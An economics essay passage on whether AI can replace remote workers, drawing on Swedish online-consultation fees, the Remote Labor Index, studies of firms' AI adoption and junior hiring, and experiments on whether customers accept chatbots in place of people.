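In Västra Götaland, patients started paying for clinic visits and online visits on the same birthday. Stockholm is a better place to estimate σ because patients there had paid €20 for clinic visits since they were 18, so only the online price changed at 20. Two other features of the system probably make the response to the fee look smaller than it would be if everyone paid. Fees were capped at €100 a year, so patients who had reached the limit could still consult online for free. One of the smaller app companies was based in Sörmland, a region that charged no fee.

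The two largest companies moved to Sörmland in 2019. If the region kept its rule, the price for 20-year-olds dropped back to zero, which would allow a test in the opposite direction. Similar estimates of σ from when the fee was introduced and when it was removed would be much more convincing than an estimate from its introduction alone.

A coverage change like Medicare's lapse is weaker evidence than the Swedish fee. Both change the price, but nobody knew whether Congress would restore Medicare's coverage.

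### A study that would measure the mode elasticity

The σ implied by the Swedish fee depends on how much time and trouble an online consultation takes a patient. We would need a third price, besides free and €25, to estimate that burden and σ separately.

An insurer could randomly assign patients to pay nothing, €25 or €100 for an online consultation while their clinic fee stayed the same. The table shows how the ratio of online to clinic visits would change under values that all fit the response to the €25 fee.

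| Time and trouble of an online consultation | σ that fits the €25 fee | Online-to-clinic ratio at €25, compared with free | Ratio at €100, compared with free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €10 | 0.6 | 47% | 24% |
| €25 | 1.1 | 47% | 18% |
| €50 | 1.8 | 47% | 13% |

The €25 column can't distinguish the rows, but the €100 column can if the sample is large enough. The insurer would have to count every visit, including later trips to an emergency department, and report results by type of illness, because an average across coughs and chest pains wouldn't describe either one accurately. The study should also last at least two years to give clinics time to adjust their staffing. Patients would need to be able to get either kind of appointment whenever they wanted, because full clinics would limit visits much as the closures did.

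Charging some patients €100 would be unpopular, and some of them would go without care. An insurer could create the same price variation more kindly by offering credits to people who choose one mode or the other.

### A study that would measure the task elasticity

Experiments on patients cannot show how far accounting replaces bricklaying. To measure that, a researcher needs the relative cost of in-person work to change for whole firms, and needs to see how those firms and their customers respond. Research on capital and labour offers a method. Grossman and Oberfield describe a study in which Raval used local wage changes that came from outside manufacturing, for example because an area became a more attractive place to live or because other industries there were hiring. Such changes are plausibly unrelated to how productive a particular factory's machines are. He found long-run elasticities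 of substitution between capital and labour of 0.3 to 0.5 within factories.

The equivalent for remote work could compare hospitals in different cities. If a new warehouse pushes up the pay of porters and orderlies in one city, the researcher would check whether hospitals there use more remote scheduling, monitoring and triage to save on porters' time. Remote services cost roughly the same everywhere, so most of the variation in relative cost would come from the local wage. This would give an estimate of σ within hospitals, and the researcher would need to do the same for other industries.

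The within-firm elasticity must then be converted into one for the whole economy. In the simplest case, Oberfield and Raval use the same weighted average as the critic's model of accountants and bricklayers, σ = w·θc + (1 − w)·θf, where θc is the elasticity for customers and θf is the elasticity within firms. Suppose θc is 0.9 and θf is 0.5. If half of spending goes to firms whose costs are 75% remote and half to firms whose costs are 25% remote, w is 0.25 and the economy's σ is 0.6. If the two kinds of firm are instead 99% and 1% remote, w is 0.96 and σ is almost 0.9.

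This method needs no assumption about how technology changed over time, because it uses firms as they are at one date, but it depends more heavily on its model than a regression does. Remote work is also a less uniform input than the formula suggests, because it comes with laptops, software and mostly graduate staff. If cheaper software leads firms to hire more graduates, who then do more of the work remotely, the researcher may attribute to software an effect that comes from skill. Grossman and Oberfield warn that a similar mistake can make estimates for capital and labour too high.

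A σ measured this way applies to one economy at one time. Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity between capital and labour in manufacturing at 0.81 in Chile, 0.84 in Colombia and 1.15 in India, all higher than in the US because factories in those countries differ more in how much capital they use. The US figure rose only from 0.67 in 1972 to 0.73 in 2007, despite large changes in what American factories made. That gives mild support for treating σ as constant over a few decades of ordinary change. But if AI multiplied remote work a hundredfold, the mix of inputs would change at nearly every firm, and researchers would have to measure σ again as that happened.

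## Does accepting a remote person mean accepting an AI?

Even a good measurement of the task elasticity would describe only remote work done by people. To forecast the effects of AI, economists also have to assume that AI can do the work people can do remotely, and that customers who accept a person on a screen will accept a machine there too. AI can now complete about 40% of a sample of freelance computer projects, up from 2.5% a year earlier. Customers' acceptance varies by service and sometimes depends on whether they know they are dealing with a machine.

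### How much remote work can AI do?

The most direct measure is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Most of these professionals sell their work on the freelance marketplace Upwork. The projects include video games, product designs, architectural drawings and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours.

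An AI agent gets the same written brief and files the freelancer got. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, partly because of better software around the model. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

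The automation rate counts a $50 project the same as a $10,000 one. Half of the projects cost $200 or less. If all 99 successes were in that half, their combined value would be at most 14% of the roughly $144,000 total. The successes are probably spread more evenly than that, but we can't tell from the rate alone what share of the work, by value, AI can do.

Mazeika and colleagues also left out 21 of Upwork's 64 categories of remote work, including work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that is hard to assess on a web page, such as back-end programming. They also excluded projects that require interaction with people. Leaving out programming probably lowers the score, because AI is relatively good at it, while leaving out contact with clients probably raises it. The brief for each project also contained everything needed to finish the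 job, whereas real clients forget to mention things and change their minds.

The index leaves out client contact, which is a serious gap for this question because patients, pupils and callers deal with a remote person live. It tests whether AI can produce a file that somebody will accept, which is a different skill from finding out what a worried patient hasn't said.

Office work can also be harder than a freelance project. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Perhaps this is because employees rely on knowledge of their organisation that a self-contained brief would spell out.

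In the CES formula, the share of income from work AI can do is therefore smaller than α, the whole remote share. If AI can do 41.3% of remote work, that share is 14% instead of 34%. If AI then multiplies that work by 100 and everything else stays the same, output rises to 1.16 times its starting level at σ = 0.5, compared with 1.51 times when AI does all remote work. At σ = 10, it rises to 12.5 times instead of 31. This calculation generously applies the index score to all remote work, and it assumes the remaining remote tasks are as hard to replace as in-person ones. The limit may not last long if the index keeps rising at its recent pace.

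### Do firms that went remote turn to AI?

In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) studied whether firms that took up remote work in the pandemic were quicker to adopt generative AI. The data are nearly all online ads for full-time US jobs. For each firm, Schubert compared the share of its ads that were for remote jobs in 2021 and most of 2022 with the share that mentioned generative AI in the year to September 2024.

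Firms that like new technology may adopt both remote work and AI, so a simple comparison of firms would mislead. Schubert therefore used an instrumental variable based on competition for staff. Workers value remote work, so a firm is under more pressure to offer it when other employers in the same cities can. That pressure has an effect only if the firm's own jobs can be done from home. The instrument multiplies the competitors' ability to offer remote work by the firm's own, both measured in 2019, and the regression controls for each separately.

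Firms with a remote share 10 percentage points higher later had a 0.4-point higher share of advertisements mentioning generative AI. Across occupations within the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points. These effects are large, because the average firm mentioned generative AI in only about 0.1% of its advertisements. A second instrument, based on commuting times, gave broadly similar results. Excluding technology firms halved the effect across firms but barely changed the effect within firms.

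Schubert attributes the effect to firms' investment in data systems and technical staff for remote work, which they could then use for AI. The effect was more than twice as large among firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert suggests that these firms found remote work unproductive and used AI to get around this. That comes close to AI replacing a remote person, but a firm that mentions AI in a job advertisement may equally be looking for a person to use it.

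The evidence that firms replaced remote workers comes from an earlier draft, in which Schubert (2025) compared the tenth of firms whose jobs were most exposed to AI with a weighted mix of other firms that had similar trends in remote hiring. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the exposed firms cut their remote hiring by about 19% relative to the others. UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the draft, *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You*, describes firms that embraced remote work early as now cutting remote hiring faster. But the 19% compares firms by their exposure to AI, not by how early they went remote.

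The technology industry also began to shrink in late 2022, which could have caused some of the fall. The 2026 version does not list this result among its findings, and its estimates of AI adoption are smaller than the draft's 0.6 and 2.2 points. Firms that went remote seem to adopt AI faster, but the evidence that they hire fewer remote people as a result is much weaker.

Baldwin and Okubo (2023), in *Are Software Automation and Teleworkers Substitutes?*, used repeated surveys of about 10,000 workers in Japan from before the pandemic to late 2022. Firms and workers that invested more in software for remote work also invested more in software for automation, and workers who expected more of one expected more of the other. Baldwin and Okubo conclude that remote work and automation look like complements, though they call the evidence "far from definitive". They use "complements" to mean that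 the two rise together, which is not the same as a σ below 1, because a firm with a large technology budget could buy both kinds of software even if each made the other less useful.

The surveys also ended just as ChatGPT appeared, so they cover an older kind of automation. *Remote Work and AI* (Gallacher, 2024), a preliminary study of 646 US occupations, reaches the opposite conclusion. Jobs that can be done from home are more exposed to AI. Among equally exposed jobs, those that can be done from home score lower on a measure of how well people and AI work together. A customer service agent, for example, is easier to replace than a surgeon who uses AI to plan an operation. The second result disappears when Gallacher groups the occupations into 22 broad categories, and both results are based on ratings of what jobs involve, not on what happened to workers.

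### Has AI or remote work reduced junior hiring?

If AI were already replacing remote workers, employment should be falling in the jobs AI can do, and among young workers it is. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports figures by Brynjolfsson and colleagues showing that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 19% relative to less exposed ones between November 2022 and June 2026. But the most exposed jobs are also the ones that went remote, and Emanuel and colleagues argue that remote work may itself have discouraged firms from hiring beginners.

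*The broken ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) compares generative AI and home working as explanations for the fall in the junior share of new hires. On its own, a rise of two standard deviations in an occupation's exposure to generative AI predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in that share by 2025. Exposure to home working, on its own, predicts a fall of about the same size. When both are in the same regression, the effect of home working remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

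The timing also fits home working better than AI. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, in the newsletter Forked Lightning, points out that the junior share in the four countries Lambert and Schindler studied was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Few firms used AI then, and even by early 2024 only 5.4% of US firms did.

The regression has difficulty separating the effects of AI exposure from those of home working, because the two exposures have a correlation of 0.77 and few jobs in the data have a lot of one and little of the other. If researchers measure AI exposure less accurately than home working, some of AI's effect will also show up as an effect of home working.

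In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) use more recent data and find a larger role for AI. They scored each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do, at successive stages from early chatbots to agents, and compared employment in early 2023 and early 2026. Total employment did not fall in the occupations whose exposure rose most, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of extra exposure.

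Dominski and colleagues' estimate of an 8% fall barely changed when they controlled for the change in each occupation's telework share. When they also controlled for the level of that share, the estimate shrank by up to half and became less precise. They do not claim to have identified a causal effect, but remote work doesn't seem to explain the whole fall.

Most of the fall came from office support jobs, especially customer service, and from young people without a degree. Technical jobs, where AI's abilities advanced most, contributed little. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in the affected jobs, so firms were probably hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing staff.

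Forked Lightning suggests that the two causes worked in sequence. When offices closed, firms moved conversations and routines into support tickets, shared documents and chat threads. AI needed these records to take over routine tasks a few years later. On this account, remote work both revealed which jobs could be automated and made jobs easier to automate.

### Do users accept a machine in the same service?

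The cleanest test keeps the service and the channel the same and changes only whether a person or a machine provides the service. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) did this by randomly assigning more than 6,200 customers to receive a financial company's sales call from either a chatbot or a human. When customers did not know they were talking to a machine, the chatbot sold as much as experienced staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it identified itself at the start, purchases fell by about 80%.

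These customers were willing to buy over the phone from a stranger, but many were no longer willing when they learned that the caller was a machine. A company that had measured only how well phone sales replace branch visits would not have predicted that. But the calls were unsolicited, and the experiment predates the chatbots that over a billion people now use.

Job applicants reacted very differently in a more recent experiment. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied 70,000 people applying for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some had a remote interview with a human recruiter and others with an AI voice agent, but human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and were 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. When a third group could choose, 78% picked the AI. Applicants may have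 liked being able to do the interview at any time, or found a machine less intimidating.

In medicine, the label seems to matter more than the content. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 patients' questions from an online forum and asked health professionals to compare a doctor's answer with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. The professionals preferred ChatGPT's in 79% of the comparisons. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people medical advice that was identical except for its stated source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when told it came from an AI or from a doctor working with one. Neither study involved patients making decisions about their own care, and the doctors in the first were volunteers answering strangers in their spare time.

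For tutoring, the closest comparison is a trial with 165 secondary pupils by Google's LearnLM team and the British education company Eedi (2025). Some pupils got help in a text chat from a human tutor, while others got messages that an AI drafted and a human tutor checked. The tutors approved 76% of the drafts with almost no changes. Pupils in the AI group solved 66% of problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for those with human tutors alone. The trial was small, and it tested AI with a person checking every message.

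Therapy has less evidence of this kind. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested a therapy chatbot in a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Symptoms improved more among people given the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. Like the trials of online tutoring, this compares a remote service with no service. Showing whether a chatbot can replace a therapist on video would require a trial that randomly assigns patients to one or the other.

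None of these experiments varied the price, so we can't use them to estimate the elasticity between AI and remote people, but they give a rough idea of how much less customers might value a machine's work. Suppose customers value a unit of AI work at a fifth of a person's, which roughly matches the drop in phone sales. In the earlier example, where AI multiplies remote work by 100, the 99 added units then count as about 20. Output would be 1.48 times its starting level instead of 1.51 at σ = 0.5, but 7 times instead of 31 at σ = 10. Valuing AI work less therefore matters most in the optimistic forecasts.

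Outright refusal has a different effect, because no amount of AI work makes up for it. If a patient will only talk to a person, her appointment belongs in the same category of the formula as bricklaying, even if the therapist is on a screen in another city.

### Trust, liability and licensing

The law can also require a human provider. An AI generally can't hold the licence that a doctor needs for a video visit. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Utah, by contrast, began a pilot in early 2026 in which software from Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions.

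Somebody also has to answer for mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed them about refunds, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that replaces remote staff with AI therefore still bears the risk, and it can't pass any of it to a professional who carries insurance and could lose their licence.

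Dominski and colleagues try to include such limits when they score jobs. They split each task into smaller steps and ask whether a person keeps an advantage because the step needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement. In their tax return example, AI may be able to gather the documents, calculate the income and fill in the form, but a person still has to authorise the return.

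Rules like these preserve some human work but not necessarily many jobs. Suppose a doctor has to approve every online consultation and the AI does everything else. If approval takes 2 minutes and a consultation used to take 20, one doctor can handle ten times as many patients, so the number of doctors needed could fall sharply. The requirement also limits how far AI can expand the service, because AI can't speed up the approvals. A hundredfold rise in remote consultations would need ten times as many hours of doctors' time as remote consultations take today.

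### Will people keep paying for people?

Some economists expect demand for human service to last even where machines are good enough. In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, gives examples of jobs that technology could have replaced long ago. Recorded music is over a century old, but the US has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. Restaurants have had ordering tablets since 2013, but the US still has 1.9 million waiters. Ozimek thinks demand for the human touch rises with income, since expensive restaurants use more staff and fewer tablets.

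He concedes that lower cost or higher quality can outweigh the human touch. Cinemas no longer employ pianists, and factories make most furniture. A reader of the article added that the US has fewer musicians per person than in 1900, because the population has grown more than fourfold while the number of musicians has grown about two and a half times.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people become richer and spend more on things whose value depends on who made or provided them. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over three quarters of past shifts in spending between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. In an experiment Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of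 an AI-made print by 21%.

He claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that workers' share of national income will hold up. The CES formula keeps the pattern of demand fixed however rich people become. If he is right, growth would push spending towards the services that AI can't supply, and those services would limit output more than the formula implies.

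Philip Trammell, co-author of the review of growth models, disagrees in the comments. At any given time the rich spend more than the poor on human service, and he thinks this has been true since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, but they spend almost nothing on human performers. Trammell attributes this to technology, which keeps creating new things to buy. Imas replies in his essay that machine-made goods displaced handmade ones because most households were too poor to pay extra for handmade goods. Past data can't easily settle this, since nobody has yet lived in an economy where manufactured goods cost almost nothing.

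Most of the examples on Ozimek's side are of limited use for the forecasts because the person is in the room. People may pay for a waiter or a live band for the company and atmosphere, and a person on a phone line can provide much less of either. These jobs are evidence that in-person work will keep its value, but they are little evidence about remote tutors or call-centre staff. Imas's art prints are a closer comparison because the buyer never meets the artist, but the experiment measured the value of owning something unique, not of being served by a person.

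Remote jobs could also survive because computing power is scarce, even if customers have no preference for people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, describes a model by Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do all work, but the economy uses its limited computing power for the work that growth depends on, such as energy and science. It may leave customer support, design and hospitality to people. Their wages could not rise above the cost of the computing needed to replace them, so workers' share of income would fall towards zero as computing grew. So far, though, firms have not spared customer service, where Dominski and colleagues find much of the fall in young workers' employment.
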